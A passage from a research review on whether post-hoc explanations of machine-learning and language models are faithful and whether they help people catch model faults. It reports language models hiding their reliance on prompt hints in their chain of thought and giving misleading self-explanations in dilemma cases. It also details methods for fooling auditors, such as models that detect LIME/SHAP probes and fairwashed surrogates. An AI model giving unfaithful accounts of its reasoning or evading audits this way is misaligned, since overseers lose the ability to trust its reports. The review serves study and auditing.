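The theorem covers the worst case, and the methods might work better on models that people actually train. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the explanations could be used to infer if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images. These results are more worrying than the theorem because nobody picked the networks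 to make the methods fail.

The theorem does not cover some questions. If the change is small enough, the gradient gives the right answer, since that is what a gradient measures, but SHAP can still fail because it depends on how the model treats people very different from the applicant. If the model is known to be linear, all the usual methods recover it. Anyone who can run the model can also change the income and look at the new score, but a refused applicant who has only a letter cannot do any of this. Testing takes more runs when many features change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's response to a ten-pixel watermark with over 90% probability and no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change.

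The theorem does not cover gradients or counterfactuals, but Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about them in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with every model that the recipient considers possible and that fits the output, then remove those that do not fit the explanation. They call the explanation informative if this rules out some patterns of predictions on other cases. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

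The same explanations become informative when the recipient knows that the model is simple enough, for example that its gradients change slowly or that it is a shallow tree. In the extreme case of the lender's formula, someone who knows it is linear can work out every possible applicant's score from one gradient and one score. So a provider can make an explanation more useful by adding a fact about the model, such as a limit on how quickly its gradients can change, but the recipient needs some reason to believe that fact.

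### Stability and explanatory inversion

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) measure whether an explanation stays the same when nothing important has changed. They call this reliability, but "stability" is clearer because it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong. They test this by adding slight noise to the input, duplicating a feature, retraining the model or moving to the next moment in a time series. The score is 1 / (1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the old and new explanations, so an explanation that never changes scores 1.

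Duplicated features caused the most problems. If the lender recorded the same debt in three columns, each with a weight of −0.3, the applicant's score would still be −0.42. But each debt column would contribute only −0.24, so income, at +0.30, would rank first. On Norwegian electricity data, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both scored about 0.5 for stability when features were duplicated. The exact figures may be unreliable, because one distance reported for SHAP is negative, which the definition rules out.

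A useless explanation can also be stable. Sengupta and colleagues compared explanations by how well a simple model could predict from the features they ranked highest. Gradient × input had an R² of 0.87 (1 would be perfect prediction) but scored only 0.21 for stability over time. An explanation that always gives the same answer scored a perfect 1 for stability and an R² of zero. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that stability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Calling it necessary seems too strong, because a faithful explanation has to change if retraining moves a model from relying on debt to relying on missed payments, even if accuracy stays the same.

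Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, look for a more specific fault that they call *explanatory inversion*, in which the explanation is led by the output that it should account for. A clerk would do this by reading "refused" and then searching the file for something bad. To test for it, Tan and colleagues train a model and then make an irrelevant feature in the test data follow the output. A sound method should give this feature no credit. They calculate an inversion score,

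IS = √[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2]

where R is the correlation between the change in a feature's attribution and the change in the output when the experimenter alters that feature. F is higher when the attributions favour the features that affect the output most. For a small neural network on tabular data, the planted feature raised SHAP's inversion score from 26% to 42% and LIME's from 27% to 44%. On a text classifier, LIME's score hardly moved. A correction that shrinks unstable attributions reduced the effect of the planted feature by only 1.8 percentage points on average.

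The inversion score is questionable, because a perfect explanation of the lender's model would do badly on it. When the applicant's income rises, the model's output and the Shapley value for income rise by the same amount, so R reaches its maximum of 1 and the inversion score is at least 71%. The synthetic data, where Tan and colleagues knew which features mattered, provides better evidence. The planted feature lowered the similarity between SHAP's attributions and the true importances from 88% to 83%.

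Even this drop may not be entirely due to errors in SHAP. If a model ignores a feature, replacing the feature's value with values from the background data never changes the output, so its exact Shapley value is zero even if the feature correlates strongly with the output. Any credit the planted feature received must therefore have come from approximations in the calculation or from the network responding slightly to it. In the second case, the explanation correctly included the feature.

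### Reasoning that a language model writes before its answer

A language model can explain itself before or after it answers. Reasoning that it writes first is called a *chain of thought*. The model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far, so this reasoning can affect the answer. An explanation written afterwards cannot have affected it. Only the later explanation is strictly post-hoc, but a chain of thought is in practice post-hoc too if the model would have given the same answer without it.

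The best-known tests plant a hint in the prompt. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, as did Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). In both studies, according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. The Anthropic study tested models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that such models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time, although they are generally more faithful than models without that training.

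The details of the design affect what such a rate means. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without help, then adds a hint towards a wrong answer. The acknowledgement rate is

(answers that switch to the hint and whose reasoning admits its influence) / (answers that switch to the hint)

with a second language model judging whether the reasoning admits it. If the hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning admits this in 20 of them, the rate is 20%. Because the model was right before, the hint is very probably what changed its answer. Open-ended questions also make it unlikely that the model would reach the hinted answer by chance.

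Without this restriction, the results are harder to interpret. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), models chose the hinted option 41–71% of the time. They would have chosen it without the hint on many of those questions, so a model that credits the hint may be misdescribing its reasoning. The researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to make them acknowledge hints more often, but the share of answers that used a hint without acknowledging it changed only slightly, and for some hints it rose.

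Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Any short text must omit most of what happens inside a network. In some models, more than half of the chains that the hint test had marked as unfaithful were faithful by other measures. A larger reasoning budget raised the rate at which models mentioned hints to as much as 90% in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can act through the written reasoning without appearing in it. For example, a hint might cause an error in the third step that leads to the hinted answer. The chain would show how the model actually reached the answer but not what caused the error.

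How much the omission matters depends on the reader. Someone checking the steps could still find the slip. Someone who wants to know whether a stray remark in the prompt decided the case would be badly misled, whether the explanation is called incomplete or unfaithful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take this stricter view in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They want researchers to test a chain's faithfulness before presenting it as an account of the model, and to publish the result with the claim. But they would still use chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

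Other experiments cut the model's reasoning short, remove steps or insert errors, and then check whether the answer changes. If it does not, the model probably did not rely on that text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reviews evidence that models sometimes continue writing long after they have settled on an answer, but that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to solve the problem. A chain of thought is therefore more credible on a hard calculation than on a question the model could have answered immediately. A recipient may not know which kind of question they have asked, because a question that is hard for a person can be easy for the model.

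*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measures how much an answer depends on earlier steps that logically should not affect it. Model uncertainty was higher for answers that depended more on such steps, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across all datasets and models. But this dependence was not consistently linked to whether the answer was right.

### Explanations that a language model writes afterwards

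One way to test an explanation written after the answer is to ask the model what change to the input would have altered its decision, then make that change and run the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this test and also measures how small the proposed change is. Size matters because a drastic change will often alter the decision without revealing what it depended on. If the lender's applicant learned only that zero debt and twice the income would have secured the loan, they would know very little about the actual threshold.

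*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much an explanation helps an observer to predict the model's other answers. Its authors, Mayne, Kang and colleagues, gave 18 leading models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted how each one would answer a similar real case that differed in at most two features. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. The gain is

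(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, explanations that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% would count as a 33% gain, because they would remove a third of the errors. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37% over 7,000 pairs of cases. The conclusion was the same when the models' chains of thought replaced the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues argue that capable models will stop falling for crude hints and making obvious reasoning errors, so tests that depend on these failures will have nothing to measure. A test of prediction will still work, but its result depends on which similar cases the experimenter chooses. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict answers, by amounts that varied with how the researchers constructed the new cases.

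A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the same tendencies may shape both a model's explanation and its next answer, so the explanation could predict the answer even if the model cannot observe its own computation.

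Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Cases like these, which look like hidden bias, were not typical. In income predictions, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the person's education differed between the two cases, while a difference in race, sex or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most.

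*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that tests of this general kind may not suit language models at all. Many of them assume that a model always gives the same answer to the same input, but a language model's answers and explanations can both vary from one run to the next. Asking for an explanation can also make the answers less accurate. Researchers can reduce the effect of the variation by averaging over thousands of cases, as Mayne and colleagues did. But a recipient has only one answer and one explanation, and cannot tell from an average gain whether that explanation is among the misleading ones.

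## Do explanations help people find out that a model is wrong?

Developers have used explanations to find serious faults in models with excellent test scores, usually by looking at many cases. People who have to judge a single answer have done less well. In most experiments, adding an explanation either made no clear difference to how many of the model's mistakes they caught, or made them more willing to accept its answers, including wrong ones. The main exceptions are tasks where people could check the explanation against something else.

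### Snow, source tags and trigger words

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME could expose a fault they had created on purpose. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to call any animal in snow a wolf. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same photographs, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

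This is a large effect, but the conditions were favourable. Snow is easy to see, both mistakes suggested it, and nearly half the students had already thought of it. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have worked it out anyway.

Researchers call a model with this kind of fault a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault of this kind that nobody had planted. They used heatmaps, which divide a model's output among the pixels, to examine a classifier that recognised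 horses. The heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner of some photographs, where a small tag gave the source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" classification, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse". The photographs came from a standard collection of 9,963 images, and nobody had noticed the tags before.

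Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a method called SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of images. They used it to find that a second model, a neural network, recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that made their photographs square. This padding was usually plain blue in photographs of aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of object by hand.

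Some faults are obvious from the list of important features. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death. If the pattern of visits changed, the predictions could go wrong. People without technical training can help remove such faults. In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, crowd workers read explanations of the newsgroup classifier and marked words that should not matter. The classifier had scored 94% on held-out data but only 57% on a new collection of religious web pages. Three rounds of deleting words and retraining took about 11 minutes of work and made it much more accurate on the new pages. The workers improved it more when an algorithm chose varied examples for them than when the examples were random.

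Explanations can also locate words that an attacker has planted. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, studied a classifier designed to resist such attacks. It hides 80% of a text's words at random, classifies what is left, repeats this 1,000 times and takes the most common verdict. They score each word by

α = (1/d) × P(winning verdict | the word is visible)

where d is the number of words in the text. A trigger word scores highly because the attacker's verdict is more common when the word is visible. Wang and Jia tested this on three collections of texts, using cases in which the attack had succeeded. The five highest-scoring words included between 89% and 98% of the trigger words. On film reviews, the figure was 89%, compared with 49% for Shapley values, although to save computation they calculated the Shapley values on the underlying classifier instead of the combined one. They also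 proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker who changes the verdict by altering a few words cannot keep all of those words off the list.

However, about two of the five words on each list were not part of the trigger, and Wang and Jia did not test whether people could tell which words these were. The method also works only on text that contains the trigger. When Shakhovska and colleagues looked for a planted phrase using only clean messages, their attributions showed no sign of it.

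### Faults that nobody suspects

In the wolf experiment, the students saw the snow in the photographs and had good reason to look for a cue like it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked what happens when the user does not know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In each training set, they marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the mark, they added it to clean images from other classes. They called the model faulty if its prediction switched to the marked class for more than 85% of these images, and healthy if it switched for fewer than 10%.

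If an image contained the tag, the faulty model's attribution map usually highlighted it, so an engineer who already suspected the tag could use the map as supporting evidence. But maps for models that did not rely on the tag often highlighted it too. The methods worked poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew it was there, because a blur has no distinct shape for a map to highlight.

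An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one, where the map has no tag to highlight. On clean hand X-rays, the maps from healthy and faulty models did differ. For three of the four attribution methods, their similarity was below 0.4 on a scale where 1 means identical, which Adebayo and colleagues describe as weak. But an engineer needs a healthy model to notice this difference, and usually doesn't have one when checking a new model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may still be effective at detecting unknown faults, but it also relies on comparing explanations from faulty and clean models.

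Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. Among participants who had not been told about possible false cues, the median was 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations apparently made people hesitate to recommend the classifier, but not reject it.

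With attribution maps, people gave a faulty classifier a median rating of 3 whether or not they had been warned about the cues. Only the group with explanations from TCAV gave it a 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept chosen by the user, so it can test for a hospital tag only after somebody has thought to check for one.

Even a visible fault has to occur in one of the cases that someone inspects. If it appears in a share p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen explanations include at least one example is

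1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fifth of the horse photographs have a source tag, heatmaps for ten photographs chosen at random have an 89% chance of including at least one tagged photograph. If one in 1,000 of the lender's applicants enters the secret promotional code, 100 randomly chosen explanations have only about a 10% chance of including such an applicant, and it would take about 3,000 to reach 95%.

### Clinicians and a biased model

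The largest test of whether explanations protect professionals from a faulty model is a randomised study in the medical journal *JAMA*. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%).

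Each clinician then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. For example, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen 226 of the clinicians also received explanations, shown as heatmaps on the chest X-rays. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

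| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The study therefore does not rule out a worthwhile benefit, though even a 7.2-point gain would make up for less than two-thirds of the harm the biased models did.

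The heatmaps did contain clues. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To find the fault, a clinician would have to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density reflects age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. This would be hard to do from three cases. A developer who could sort hundreds of heatmaps by patient age would have a much better chance.

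Smaller medical studies also found that explanations added little benefit beyond the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an attribution map. The last increase was not statistically significant. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that explanations did not significantly change how closely doctors followed the AI. Some doctors said the features listed as important did not seem physiologically plausible. The paper also cites a study of psychiatric prescribing in which explanations did not protect clinicians from intentionally bad recommendations.

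### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

Explanations can increase over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong answer from an AI system. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people more likely to rely on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. They use "explanation", as most studies of language models do, to mean the supporting details that a chatbot gives for its answer, which need not describe how the model reached it. Such an explanation is an argument for the answer, so it's not surprising that it persuades people.

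Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern with 320 participants, who predicted whether a student had passed a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. They had help from the language model GPT-4o, whose predictions were right roughly 70% of the time. Participants followed the model more often when it added a neutral explanation, but they were no more accurate. An unplanned analysis suggested that this was because explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Explanations written to be very persuasive did not increase reliance further, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

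An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. Participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, they were right 48.8% of the time, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

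*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people who mostly could not check a model's answers themselves. The participants had finished high school, and the questions came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong. The participants were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw different material alongside the answers.

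| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and full reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides improve their judgement. Their figures are less clear. The full reasoning made people accept more right answers but barely changed how many wrong ones they accepted. Each percentage also rests on only about 100 judgements, so a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance. Presenting both sides looks promising but needs a larger test.

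More worryingly, participants judged the answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. In those cases they accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time. They were also most likely to say that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written that argument afterwards.

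### Explanations that people can check

Explanations did much better in another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments. Eighty people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI whose answers were right 60% of the time. People who saw the AI's explanations as well as its answers corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answers. The group that saw explanations also agreed with the AI's right answers more often, and its overall accuracy was 72.5%, better than the AI's own. Each group had only 20 people, but the improvement in accuracy was large. The paper gives identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, which may be a copying mistake.

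The likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can see when an explanation relies on a premise that isn't there or draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. The visual puzzles also contained all the necessary information, but comparing a paragraph of text with a pattern of shapes is harder. When Cohen and colleagues tested explanations on similar puzzles with separate groups, people who saw explanations corrected 16% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

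Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the answer came with links to sources, which suggests that checkable material helps. Even someone who knows nothing about the subject can see a contradiction. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, so readers cannot count on finding one.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) describe a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people could open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes this experiment, reports that 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. Explanations did not increase over-reliance here, and participants often used the documents to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. Checking was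 unusually easy because the documents were one click away in the same window. Warren and colleagues note that in an earlier study, people followed links to sources only 22–28% of the time.

Explanations can also discourage people from checking. Warren and colleagues' participants used the documents less when they had an explanation to read. Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) showed that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were meant to judge, although people did not accept more of the AI's advice. The harm from an incorrect explanation may also persist. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which incorrect explanations made people worse at recognising architectural styles even after they had stopped using the AI.

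### Many cases or one decision

Developers can reasonably expect explanations to suggest faults worth investigating. They can generate thousands of explanations, group similar ones and test a suspicion by changing the input, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari. Some suspicions will be false alarms. Finding nothing wrong is only weak evidence that the model is sound, because a fault may be rare or hard to see in the features shown.

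A person facing a single decision has much less information. If the lender's notice gives debt as the main reason for refusal, the applicant can compare the amount the lender recorded with what they owe, which could expose a clerk's typing error. But the notice would look the same in the lender's second town, where the formula is little better than chance. An applicant there would need to know how often the lender had recently been wrong.

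## How can an explanation be falsified at the source?

A provider can mislead people about its model in several ways, most of which leave the explanation software unchanged. It can build a model that behaves differently while someone is examining it, explain the model using an imitation that makes it look better, or choose the comparison cases and the explanation method. People who control only the input, the training data or the reported scores can also change an explanation, sometimes without the provider knowing. Each defence that researchers have proposed deals with only some of these problems.

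### A model that recognises artificial inputs

LIME and SHAP explain a real case by running the model on invented variations of it, many of them implausible. Suppose the lender's file records both monthly and yearly income. For every real applicant, the yearly figure is twelve times the monthly one. LIME varies the two separately, so they match for almost none of its invented applicants.

A lender that secretly wanted to refuse everyone from a certain district could take advantage of this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, give the general form of such a model:

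e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased model and ψ is a harmless one. The system applies f to real applicants and ψ to nearly all of LIME's invented applicants, so LIME's coefficients describe ψ. Nobody has tampered with LIME, and a regulator who ran it independently would get the same result. The coefficients correctly describe how the system treats invented applicants, but the regulator wanted to know how it treats real ones.

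Slack and colleagues tested this with models that were as biased as possible. One predicted reoffending among 6,172 Florida defendants from race alone. Another judged the credit risk of 1,000 German loan applicants from gender alone. The harmless model relied on a decoy feature instead. The table shows the results with a single decoy, on cases held back from training.

| Data and hidden feature | Method | Hidden feature lost first place | Decisions matching the biased model |
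|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, race | LIME | 100% | 100% |
| Reoffending, race | SHAP | 84% | 91% |
| Credit, gender | LIME | 91% | 100% |
| Credit, gender | SHAP | 85% | 80% |

The provider could fool LIME without changing any of the biased model's decisions. Fooling SHAP changed a fifth of the credit decisions, because the disguised model sometimes misclassified real applicants as artificial ones. SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless model combined two decoys. Race then dropped from first place in SHAP's ranking for only 67% of defendants. Slack and colleagues suggest that Shapley values have to add up to a fixed total, which spreads the attribution across several features when no single one accounts for the output.

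The provider also needs some idea of which method the regulator will use. Models disguised against LIME did not fool SHAP, and models disguised against SHAP had mixed success against LIME. But the disguise worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed a method's settings (the width of LIME's neighbourhood or the number of background cases for SHAP).

Gradients measure the model's slope at the real case, so they need no artificial inputs, but they are vulnerable for a related reason. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from geometry to show that if real cases lie on a surface within the space of all possible inputs, a provider can freely choose the model's slope in the directions that lead straight off that surface without changing the model's outputs on it.

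The lender's two income columns, for example, are equal for every real applicant once standardised. The lender can therefore add 5 × (yearly − monthly) to a score based on yearly income without changing anybody's result. But the gradient changes from 0.6 for yearly income and 0 for monthly income to 5.6 and −5. An applicant who saw the new gradient might conclude that a higher monthly income would count against them.

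### A flattering imitation

A provider can also leave the model alone and misdescribe it. Some explanations are surrogates, which are simple models that imitate a complicated one. A short list of if-then rules, for example, might reproduce most of a lender's decisions. Usually many different lists do so about equally well, and the provider can publish whichever looks best. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical values. They wrote a program that searches for rule lists with a low value of

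(1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λ · length

The error is the share of cases in which the rules give a different output from the original model. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and β sets how much weight the search gives to making the rules look fair.

A surrogate can make a model look much fairer than it is while disagreeing with it on only a few decisions. Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 men and 235 of 500 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A surrogate that wrongly counts another 35 women as approved, but otherwise matches the model, has a gap of only 6 points and still agrees with the model on 96.5% of decisions.

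Aïvodji and colleagues found such surrogates for real data. A model that predicted income from US census records had a gap of 13 points between men and women. The surrogate they selected had a gap of under 6 points and agreed with the model 91% of the time. On the Florida records, the racial gap was 17 points in the model and 8 in the surrogate, but the two agreed on only 75% of cases. The Florida surrogate would be hard to defend to anyone who could compare its rules with the model's decisions.

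Individual explanations were easier to fake because the surrogate has to match only one decision. The researchers looked at 2,634 women in the census data who had received an unfavourable prediction and whose closest matches included men and women whom the model treated differently. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same prediction and showed no gap between the men and women among her closest matches.

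Testing a fairwashed surrogate on new people may not expose it. In the 2019 experiments, the surrogates tended to agree with the model slightly less often on new cases. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) showed in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such surrogates can also make later unfair decisions look fair, and can even do this for other models. They expect detection to be difficult in practice. They propose calculating how much unfairness varies among all the surrogates that closely imitate the model. If the range is wide, a fair-looking surrogate is weak evidence that the model is fair.

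### Choosing the comparison cases

The lender's refused applicant got different Shapley values when the background data changed from all applicants to those who only just passed. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that exploits this dependence without changing the model or SHAP. In the paper's scenario, an auditor has found that a company's model favours men. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate differences between the groups, such as income. To check, the auditor divides the gap among the features by averaging Shapley values that compare women with men. For privacy reasons, the company provides only a sample of each group, and it selects the men in a way that favours its case.

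Suppose the model takes one point off the score of any woman with high debt, but not off a man's. If we compare such a woman with a man who also has high debt, revealing her sex always lowers the score by one point, so sex gets −1. If the man has low debt, revealing her sex lowers the score only when her debt has already been revealed. Averaging over the two orders in which sex and debt can be revealed gives −0.5 to each. By including plenty of men with low debt in the comparison sample, the company can make sex look about half as important as it would against men with high debt. This would not work if the model took a fixed amount off every woman's score, because sex would then get the same value whichever man she was compared with.

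A sample full of men with low debt might look suspicious because their scores would be unusually good. The company therefore selects men so that the sample's scores stay close to those of the whole group. Laberge and colleagues gave their auditor the model's outputs for everyone in the data and two statistical tests for comparing them with the outputs in the sample.

The researchers carried out 46 attacks on four datasets, using samples of 200 people or communities. On the Florida records and data from a bank's marketing campaign, the attribution of the sensitive feature typically fell by about 90%. On the census data and a dataset about crime in US communities, it typically fell by about 50%, although one attack reduced it by 90%. The auditor's tests, which compared only outputs, consistently failed to detect the selection. An auditor who could also see everybody's income and debt would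 have a better chance, but could then choose the sample without the company's help.

### Choosing among true statements

A provider may be able to mislead without saying anything false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that unjustifiably favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have received the loan with twice the income, but not that they would also have received it as a member of the favoured group.

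A provider usually has many explanations to choose from. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, used a common type of model and found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German credit data. When attribution methods disagree with each other, the provider can choose among those too.

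The provider can also choose between models that are about equally accurate. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on a diabetes dataset, and the two made the same prediction in 94% of cases. Even when both models made the same prediction for a patient, their SHAP values could differ considerably. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that were true of one model also held for another that had reached the same decision. A lender could therefore try several good models and keep the one with the most convenient explanations, and nothing in the model or the explanation software would show that it had done so.

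### Changing only the input

Someone who cannot alter the model may still be able to alter its input. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs that completely changed their explanations but had almost no effect on the network's output. They could choose the new explanation in advance. They gave a photograph of a dog the attribution map of a cat, and gave another picture a map containing the words "this explanation was manipulated".

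They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. Every image kept its classification, and the new maps closely resembled the chosen ones. The attacker needed access to the network's internals to make the changes.

We can see why this is possible by thinking of the output as the height of a landscape. A person who walks along a contour line stays at the same height. The gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour, so its direction changes wherever the contour bends. If the contour bends sharply, a short walk along it can change the gradient's direction a lot.

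Suppose that near one applicant, a complicated model's contours of income and debt are circles, and the applicant is on a circle with a radius of 0.01. Moving a quarter of the way round changes income and debt by only 0.01 each and leaves the score exactly as it was. But the gradient turns through 90 degrees. Before the move, only income mattered, and now only debt does. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general limit for two nearby points p and q on the same contour:

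‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ · d(p, q)

Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, d is the distance along the contour and λ is the sharpest curvature in the area. The circle has a curvature of 1/0.01 = 100, so n can change a lot over even a tiny distance. Many image networks have higher curvature still. They consist of units called ReLUs, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The contours of these networks are flat pieces joined at sharp corners, where the curvature is infinite.

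The altered map is the network's real map for the altered image, so an honest provider would calculate it correctly and pass it on. A doctor might then see the right diagnosis with the wrong part of the scan highlighted.

*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the model's predictions and explanations. The attack takes an image from the class with the second-highest predicted probability and faintly blends that image's most influential pixels into the original image. The researchers measured how much the explanation changed relative to its original size and compared this with the effect of random noise.

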